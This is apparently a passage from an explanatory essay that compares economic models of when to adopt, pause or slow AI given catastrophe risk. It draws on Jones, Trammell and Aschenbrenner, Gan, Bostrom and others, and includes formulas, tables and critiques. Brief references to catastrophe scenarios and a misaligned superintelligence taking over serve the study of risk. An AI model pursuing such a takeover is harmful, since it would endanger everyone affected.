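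Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being at a certain level of technology from transition risk, the risk of moving to a new level. They classify the risk in Jones's AI model as transition risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual catastrophe rate, each doubling of consumption carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, and that chance is the same however quickly consumption doubles.

The latest version of the paper makes the same distinction. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes its statement that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The growth rate that minimises total risk may then be finite, but remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. 2PM concludes that pausing doesn't reduce danger and that people should outrun risk instead of waiting for it to pass,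 which goes well beyond the paper's argument. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results don't count against regulating risky technologies, and that the effect of faster growth on transition risk is ambiguous.

Their central result also applies only when every technology that affects the danger speeds up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive value to zero. This is a serious limitation here, because the planner is deciding about one particular technology. Speeding up vaccines and speeding up engineered diseases have opposite effects, and a general case for growth doesn't show which of the two a new technology resembles.

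### Criticism of the model

The criticisms mostly concern earlier versions of the work, which began with Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Ben Snodin examined the draft's conclusions in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* and judged them not very robust. He thought they should move an undecided reader a little towards believing that growth reduces existential risk. His main concern was that the draft's equation makes danger depend on total consumption, total spending on safety and three constants, while real-world influences on danger could be far more complicated.

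That concern still applies to the main model in the 2024 version, which again uses constants to describe how danger responds to technology and safety. The result requires β to be larger than α, which means a society can always reduce danger by holding consumption steady and putting all new resources into safety. If β is no larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their results to less specific equations in an appendix, but we cannot establish from equations alone that a society will always have enough resources to keep itself safe.

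Later versions address some of the objections. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Snodin asked what would happen if danger depended on how fast technology changes, and the 2024 version includes a model of this. *Book Review*, a forum review of the earlier paper, objected that the paper treats innovation as a response to profit, when governments and accidents also produce it. The 2024 model avoids this issue by taking the growth of technology as given.

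The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. In the model, a single planner spends the right amount on safety as soon as such spending is worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by conventional standards. Economic growth might not change this if the danger comes from rival countries or companies, since each would bear the burden of its own caution but share the benefit with everyone else.

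Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the dangers it creates. Clancy describes Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth as counter-intuitive. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technology was contrary to the spirit of the industrial age and that people could only muddle through. Clancy replies that this may not hold today. If transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years spent developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable.

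## When the annual risk is unknown or can be reduced

The planner in Jones's simple model knows the annual catastrophe rate and cannot change it, so would gain nothing from giving protective technologies a head start. Real decision-makers are unsure of the rate, and they can study the technology, delay it or pay to make it safer.

### A rate of either 1% or 2%

Suppose the planner thinks that rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely, with growth of 10% and a value of life of six as before. One rate calls for forty years of use and the other for none. The expected utility of T years of use is

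(½e^(−0.01T) + ½e^(−0.02T)) × (6 + 0.1T)

The chance of catastrophe in the first year is 1.5%, the average of the two rates. The expected loss is therefore $3,600, which is less than the $4,000 gain, so the planner starts.

Survival is then evidence of a lower rate, because a world with a 1% rate is more likely to last than one with a 2% rate. The stopping rule still works if δ is the planner's current average estimate of the rate. After 7.5 safe years, the estimate is 1.48% and the benefit–cost ratio and v have both risen to 6.75, so the planner stops. A planner who knew that the rate was 1.5% would stop after 6.7 years. Learning from survival delays stopping by less than a year because survival is weak evidence. Even forty safe years would lower the estimate only to 1.40%.

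Using the technology for 7.5 years gives an expected utility of 6.04, only slightly more than the 6 from refusing it. If the planner could learn the true rate first, they would use the technology for forty years at 1% and refuse it at 2%, which gives an expected utility of 6.35. Learning the rate first is therefore worth as much as a 37% rise in consumption with no added risk.

The planner can't get this information by trying the technology out, because the only unfavourable evidence that use can produce is the catastrophe itself, and by then it is too late to refuse the technology. The evidence has to come before use, from sources such as laboratory tests or a better theory of how the technology fails.

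If growth and danger are spread over time and there is no ordinary growth, a planner with a 2% discount rate would rather wait a century to learn the true annual risk than start now without knowing it. At a 4% discount rate, the longest acceptable wait is 48 years. With 2% ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate, the refusal threshold is 1.14%, so a planner whose average estimate of the annual risk is 1.5% wouldn't start without better evidence.

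Checking only the first year can mislead when the possible rates are far apart. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 4%, the average is 2.1%, well above the usual threshold of 1.67%. The logarithmic planner in the simple model should still use the technology for 440 years, at a cumulative risk of 79%. The dangerous version would almost certainly have ended the world by then, but the safer version would have made any survivors more than 10^19 times richer. This result also depends on logarithmic utility at impossible levels of consumption, and a planner with γ = 2 would refuse the technology.

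### Gradual adoption

Waiting makes more sense if evidence arrives in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can use an old, safe technology or the new one, which improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster arrives at a constant rate, so each year without one makes danger less likely. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how advanced it has become.

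If both technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g0) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g)]

Q_N and Q_O are the output the sector would get from the new and old technologies, and g and g0 are their growth rates. The technology is dangerous with probability p, and if it is, the disaster arrives at rate λ. The probability that the sector gets stuck with the technology is η. The damage, d, is a multiple of the sector's output from the new technology. The left side is this year's gain from adopting, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology forever.

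In their example, society initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. A dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster, half of the sectors using it cannot stop, and the damage is between one and five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%. The least vulnerable sectors should adopt first and the most vulnerable last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

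Adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%. Faster growth can slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, whereas under the stopping rule it always favours use. In their model, a faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and more of its total benefit lies in the distant future, so a few years of delay matter less. Their formula implies that the first sectors adopt the 3.8% technology after 9 years and the 2.6% technology after 18, but that the slower technology is more widely adopted after about 22 years. Faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

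Waiting sacrifices little in this model because of two assumptions. Evidence about the danger arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and the technology improves even if nobody uses it. A sector that adopts in year 30 gets thirty years of improvement at once. Jones's planner, by contrast, gets growth only by using the technology and learns about the danger only by surviving it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. That is possible only if a disaster in one sector leaves the others intact.

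The planner in their model is also risk-neutral, so it is cautious only because some damage can't be undone. Private firms adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most vulnerable sectors until the danger looks small enough.

### Waiting for a safer technology

The technology can also become safer over time. Suppose the annual catastrophe rate is 2% today and safety research lowers it by 10% a year. The rate falls below the refusal threshold of 1.67% after 1.8 years, so a planner who would refuse forever if the rate stayed at 2% should only delay.

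The best delay is longer than 1.8 years. At the threshold the best period of use is zero years, so starting then gains nothing. How much longer to wait depends on whether the research can continue once the technology is running. With a 2% discount rate and no ordinary growth:

- If the rate falls only during the wait, the planner should wait about 28 years, until the rate is 0.12%.
- If it keeps falling during use as well, the planner should wait about 8 years, until the rate is 0.92%, and never needs to stop. The benefit–cost ratio then rises by 10% a year, faster than v.

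In the second case the planner delays starting even after the rate drops below 1.67%, because a catastrophe now would also destroy all the growth that the technology could safely bring later. The planner starts when a year's growth is worth more than the expected loss of that whole future.

If the rate falls only as people learn to make the technology safe by running it, waiting achieves nothing. In the simple model, the planner should start immediately, even at 2%. Expected utility dips slightly at first and is back above 6 before the end of the fifth year. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether safety research can make progress without running the technology.

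Houlden tested pauses in his extension of Jones's model, with 30% growth under AI, 2% growth otherwise and an annual catastrophe rate of 1%. He assumed a six-month pause would lower the rate to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The planner always uses the technology for longer after the pause, but the pause usually lowers welfare. It raises welfare only if γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the total value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%.

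Pausing sacrifices a lot of consumption in these cases because half a year at 30% growth raises consumption by about 15%. The loss is much smaller at Jones's 10% growth. With a 2% discount rate and no ordinary growth, a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% raises the logarithmic planner's expected total utility from 328 to 332.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the rate falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if the rate fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. He describes a worthwhile pause of five years, which lowers the rate from 1% to 0.6%, and one of thirteen years, which lowers it to 0.27%.

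In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. It had searched for local rather than global optima, and the corrected code finds that pausing is best in more cases. For the 2% technology above, for example, a search that tries only small changes would miss the gain from waiting 28 years, because a one-year pause gains nothing. Houlden left the original table in the post, and it understates the case for pausing.

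He also warns that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that it would have to come with investment in safety.

### Paying for a lower rate

Under the stopping rule, a safety measure that slows growth is worth adopting if v times the reduction in the annual catastrophe rate is larger than the growth lost. Lowering the rate by one percentage point is worth six percentage points of growth when v is six, and ten points after forty years of use, when v is ten. A planner who could reduce the technology's annual risk from 2% to 1% should start using it as long as it still delivered growth of more than 6%.

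In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is about 5% of GDP a year when spread over two decades.

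That is what people would pay to remove the risk entirely, which may not be possible at any price. In Jones's model, society faces a single danger at the end of a ten-year period and spends a share of its income during that period on reducing the risk. In his main case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

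| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |

The best share to spend on reducing the risk is lower when spending is very effective, because a smaller amount already removes most of the risk, and also when it is ineffective, because the money is better spent on consumption. The best share would be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, or if the risk were 0.1%.

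Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. These proportions depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. The results make a good case for substantial spending if safety research works reasonably well, but they aren't evidence that it does.

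Jones uses γ = 2 here. Under logarithmic utility, with the same value of life, the best share in the main case would be 18%. The choice of γ matters far less than for the stopping time, because this decision doesn't depend on how much people would enjoy a 55-fold rise in consumption.

### A rate that rises with use

A technology may instead become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The first-year test doesn't change, so a planner in the simple model still starts whenever the initial rate is below 1.67%. But the benefit–cost ratio now falls while v rises, so the two become equal much sooner. The table shows the logarithmic planner's stopping time when the rate starts at 1% and rises with each year of use.

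| Rise in the rate per year of use | Stopping time | Rate at the end | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 1% | 33% |
| 1% | 21 years | 1.23% | 21% |
| 5% | 7.8 years | 1.48% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 4.4 years | 1.55% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the annual risk grows in proportion to consumption. In the second row, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.23%, but even this nearly halves the period of use. A planner who mistook a rate rising by 5% a year for a constant one, and used the technology for the full forty years, would face a cumulative risk of 72%. A good safety record in the early years should not reassure the planner, because the risk is lowest then.

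### Limits on risk and on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) focuses on danger that rises with capability. It asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk from AI below a fixed ceiling and to keep development from falling too far behind schedule. The numbers are judgments rather than estimates, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

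Gan sets the ceiling at a rate of 4.9% a month for three leading companies together, and the deadline at twelve months' delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, within the total of 30 months that the deadline allows. This margin depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. If the true productivity is below 57% of the guess, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

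Gan proposes a policy of learning first, in which the companies put all their computing power into safety research for a year and then follow the original development path a year late. Since computing power quadruples in that time, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay in safety research. The companies keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the guess. At exactly 69%, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months, and would lose 13% of the value of those services over five years.

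A month's pause is worthwhile in this model if the danger it removes from the future exceeds the danger of running the current AI for another month. Early in the scenario, current systems are fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead, so pausing is worthwhile. With safety research at its usual level, it stops being worthwhile just before month 16. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to month 9. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

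If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm, because society spends longer exposed to each dangerous system. In that case, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An early pause can still help slightly, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the companies then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

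Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. The logarithmic planner can compare them. Starting from v = 6, the planner should accept a one-time risk of 8% for any rise in consumption above 69%, but a risk of 75% only if consumption rose about 66 million-fold. The ceiling is very loose by this planner's standards. Its rate of 4.9% a month is about 59% a year, 35 times the refusal threshold for a technology that brings 10% growth. Operating at the ceiling would make sense only while consumption grew by more than 350% a year.

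## Longer lives, future generations, and one death compared with everyone's

The analysis so far assumes that the technology only makes people richer. But a technology that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease, and so save lives as well as endanger them. Jones found that such cures greatly increase the risk worth taking, even for a very risk-averse planner. They also make the answer depend on whose lives the planner counts.

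### Saved lives and lost lives

As people get richer, v, the value of a year of life, keeps rising, so extra consumption compensates less and less for a risk of death. Saved lives compensate equally well however high v gets, because when v doubles, the lives saved and the lives at risk both become worth twice as much.

Suppose each year of use carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and also prevents the deaths of 0.5% of the population. At today's consumption, the risk costs $2,400 a person and the saved lives are worth $1,200. After forty years of 10% growth, these figures rise to $218,000 and $109,000. The saved lives offset half the cost of the risk however rich people become.

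If use raises population growth by n and births don't change, Houlden's rule for a growing population applies, and the planner stops at

v = g/(δ − n)

The refusal threshold becomes g/v0 + n, so each percentage point of extra population growth raises it by one point. If n is 0.5%, the threshold rises from 1.67% to 2.17%, and the logarithmic planner would use a technology with a 2% annual risk for 6.7 years instead of refusing it. At a 1% annual risk, the stopping time would rise from 40 years to 140 and the cumulative risk from 33% to 75%. With γ = 2 and the same annual risk, the stopping time would rise from 4.5 years to 11.

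Once the population growth rate n reaches the annual risk δ, the planner has no reason to stop. If both are 1%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred years of use, with 2.7 times as many people if it does. After five hundred years the chance is 0.7%, with 148 times as many people. The expected number of people alive is the same as today in both cases, so the planner treats population growth as fully offsetting the danger and counts economic growth as a pure gain. This is true for every γ. There is then no best stopping time, as can also happen when γ is below 1.

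### How halving the death rate changes the acceptable risk

Jones includes longer lives in his second model, where adoption is permanent. In this model, 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes that AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the one-time risk cut-offs.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
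|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, longer lives account for most of the 29%. Halving the death rate without speeding up growth would justify a risk of 26%. That figure is 25% at γ = 3 and 28% under logarithmic utility, so risk aversion has little effect on it.

This is because deaths act like discounting. In Jones's example, the discount rate minus the birth rate is 1% a year and the death rate adds another 1%, so future utility loses weight at 2% a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. A planner will accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything for that gain, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

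The planner in this calculation accepts the risk in exchange for a larger population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, whether or not they are the same people as the year before. If births fell as much as deaths, the population would grow no faster than before, and the cut-off at γ = 2 would go back to 4.9%.

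The same arithmetic applies to one living person who discounts the future at 1% a year and whose annual chance of dying falls from 1% to 0.5%. That person gains a longer life and would accept the 29% risk whatever happened to the birth rate.

### Giving the future more weight

Jones next lowers the discount rate in the case where AI makes consumption infinite. The rates in the table are discount rates minus the birth rate, so one of them can be negative.

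| γ | Same death rate, 1% | Same death rate, −0.45% | Half the death rate, 1% | Half the death rate, −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI doesn't save lives, a planner with γ above 1 accepts less risk when they give the future more weight, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. When the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate is 0.1%, the cut-off for γ = 2 is only 0.7%, and it falls to zero as that adjusted rate does.

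If AI halves the death rate, the planner accepts much more risk. With the lower discount rate, future utility loses weight at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant stream of utility is therefore worth eleven times as much with AI, and the planner would accept a risk of about ten in eleven to get it.

The 91% is very sensitive to Jones's choice of −0.45%. At γ = 2, a rate of zero would give a cut-off of 52%, and −0.4% would give 84%. At −0.5%, total utility with AI would be infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. These results depend on the population growing half a percentage point faster forever, which would make it 148 times larger after a thousand years and about 22,000 times larger after two thousand. No planet could support that, so the 91% is a poor guide to how much risk a long-lived society should accept.

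Jones offers a second example without permanent population growth. A fixed number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years with constant utility, and the planner doesn't discount the future. With 100 million births a year and lives of 100 years, the population is 10 billion. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population to 20 billion, so the planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. For a tenfold increase in lifespan, the planner would accept a risk of up to 90%.

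### The objection to counting total population

A planner who accepts such a gamble once has the same reason to accept it again. Suppose each gamble doubles the population with 51% probability and otherwise kills everyone. Each one raises the expected population by 2%, so the planner takes it every time. After ten gambles, humanity has a 0.12% chance of still existing.

harsimony makes this objection to Jones's second model. The acceptable risk rises in a straight line as population growth under AI rises, and it reaches 100% when population growth equals the discount rate. In harsimony's example, AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and the planner accepts a 52% risk of extinction. A society that made repeated decisions in this way would be sure to destroy itself.

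harsimony's logarithmic utility of population, under which each extra person adds less than the one before, lowers the acceptable risk to 36%. A more cautious version, which applies a CRRA function to population, lowers it to 8%. With today's population as the starting point, the 8% stays the same whatever AI does to population growth, so extra people count for almost nothing.

The logarithmic version has a problem with its zero point, much like the one with the life constant. To simplify the mathematics, harsimony sets the starting population to one. But extinction has a utility of zero, so the unit of population affects the answer. If the unit is one person, the planner would accept a risk of at most 3% to double a population of 8 billion. If it is a million people, the limit is 7%. If it is today's population, the present world has a utility of zero, the same as extinction, and the planner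 would accept almost any risk to double it. Wage studies helped Jones choose the life constant, but there is no market evidence of what people would risk to have more people in the world.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use a simpler adjustment, raising the population growth factor to a power θ (theta) between zero and one. At θ = 1 the planner cares about total utility, and at θ = 0 only about average utility. In the stopping problem, extra population growth of n then raises the refusal threshold by about θ × n. If n is 0.5%, the threshold is 2.17% at θ = 1, 1.92% at θ = ½ and 1.67% at θ = 0.

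### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He compares superintelligence with risky heart surgery because everyone alive will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

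His first model ignores consumption. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

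Bostrom also lets the value of extra years fall as life gets longer. He uses a CRRA function of length of life, with a medium risk aversion of 0.26 taken from health economics, and this lowers the 97% limit only to 93%. Someone with this risk aversion would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were 40%. The 0.26 isn't comparable with Jones's γ, which measures risk aversion over consumption.

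Discounting matters much more. At 3% a year, with no risk aversion and no improvement in the quality of life, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for little. Making life twice as good raises the limit to 72%, and adding the medium risk aversion lowers it to 61%. These are still high risks, but the 97% limit applies only to someone who cares as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

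Counting only living people would change little if the technology didn't lengthen their lives. With 2% ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate, it would raise Jones's refusal threshold only from 1.14% to 1.24%. The effect is large if the technology does lengthen lives. In Jones's simple model, a planner who counted only living people would accept an annual catastrophe rate of up to 2.4%, even with no growth, if the technology cut the annual risk of death from 2.5% to 0.07% while it was running. With 10% growth, the threshold would be 4.1%. The threshold for a planner who counted everyone who will ever live would stay at 1.67% if births fell as much as deaths.

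### Waiting for safer superintelligence

People may do better to delay a launch if safety research is making it less dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, the launch risk falls by a constant percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. The table gives the best delay under his formula, assuming no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
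|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

When research reduces the risk slowly, waiting achieves little, so people should launch even if the risk is high. When research makes fast progress, a short delay removes most of the danger. The longest delays are warranted only when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high.

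Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In his later models, the best policy is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, the developers don't know the initial risk and run a new test each time research has cut the danger by another 20%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

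The best launch date also differs between people. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk is down to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

One could resist these conclusions by denying that living far beyond seventy is much of a benefit. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify much longer delays. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that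 very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much they would value living for centuries more.

### Criticism of Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people of their importance. Häggström expects Bostrom to disown any reckless policy as merely the result of a calculation, but thinks he is still responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future people.

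Häggström also objects that the paper measures wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom also cites none showing that people would accept such risks.

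His third objection is that no one should build superintelligence until a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and he calls Bostrom's silence on this elitist. The objection would apply even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is in the patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

In replies to commenters, Bostrom said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it's useful to study the parts separately. He pointed out that his earlier papers had instead counted all possible future people. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

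These replies justify doing the calculation but not acting on it. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He is less careful in his conclusion, where he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count.

Even a little concern for future people changes the result considerably. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. People willing to give up that 10% could wait 19.6 years, when the risk would be 6.3%.

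### Is a chance of extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

Bostrom notes that the launch risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone, with 1,400 more years for all if they survive, the same as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 more years. Either way, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42. Many people who might consider the first option would find the second monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

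Jones points out that his planner similarly treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious cut-offs.

A planner who only adds up lives can already have a reason to treat a certain loss of 10% of people differently from a 10% chance of extinction, because a population can recover from the loss. If it recovers steadily over fifty years, the certain loss removes only 37% as many expected discounted years of life as the extinction risk at a 2% discount rate, and 21% as many at 1%. This doesn't lower the refusal threshold, because Jones's planner already counts every future year that extinction would destroy.

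The threshold does fall if extinction is worse than the loss of all those years of life. Growiec and Prettner mention the loss of human history and heritage, for example. An expected-utility maximiser can allow for this by giving each year after extinction a utility of −L instead of zero. The logarithmic planner then continues while v + L is below g/δ, and the refusal threshold becomes g/(v0 + L).

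If L is 2, the threshold falls from 1.67% to 1.25%, and the stopping time at a 1% annual risk falls from 40 years to 20. If L is 4, the planner refuses the technology at a 1% risk. Extinction therefore only has to be two-thirds worse than the loss of everyone's years of life for the planner to reject the technology instead of using it for 40 years. The same adjustment applies to a catastrophe that people survive in conditions worse than death.

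Bostrom suggests that people might survive even if a superintelligence with the wrong goals took over, so the acceptable probability of building one could be higher than the acceptable probability of extinction.

### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner find little in the economics of catastrophe about how extinction differs from individual deaths. They cite the economist Arthur Robson, who studied how evolution might shape attitudes to risk. He concluded that individuals should prefer a risk that strikes each of them independently to an equally large risk that strikes everyone at once.

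Suppose that 10% of each generation dies before having children. If the survivors have about 11% more children, the population stays the same size indefinitely. Now suppose instead that each generation faces a 10% chance that everyone dies. The chance of lasting fifty generations is then only about 0.5%, however many children people have. Having more children therefore protects a family line against separate deaths but not against extinction.

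Growiec and Prettner use this difference to work out how each kind of risk should affect patience. In their model, each person has an annual probability m of dying, and humanity has an annual probability M of going extinct. They leave out every other reason for discounting. The table gives the discount rates when both risks are 1% and the population is constant.

| Whose interests count | What reduces the weight of the future | Discount rate |
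|---|---|---|
| One selfish individual | Own death and extinction | 2% |
| A family line | Extinction only | 1% |
| A person's genes, if a child counts for half | Extinction and half of the individual death rate | 1.5% |
| All of society, in the long run | Extinction only | 1% |

The selfish individual treats dying alone the same as dying with everyone else. For the family and for society, births make up for ordinary deaths, so only extinction reduces the weight given to the future.

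Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should become less patient, and therefore less willing to pay to prevent extinction. Suppose extinction is the only reason for discounting and each year of survival has a utility of one. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% raises expected total utility from 100 to 200. Cutting it from 2% to 1.5% raises the total only from 50 to 67. The same reduction is worth less in the more dangerous world, because the people it saves are more likely to die in a later catastrophe.

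The paradox weakens if people can remove most of the danger. Cutting the annual risk from 2% to 0.5% raises the total from 50 to 200, a larger gain than cutting it from 1% to 0.5%. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner say that people might support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk.

In Jones's model, believing that other sources add a 1% annual risk raises the planner's refusal threshold only from 1.14% to 1.2%, assuming 2% ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate.
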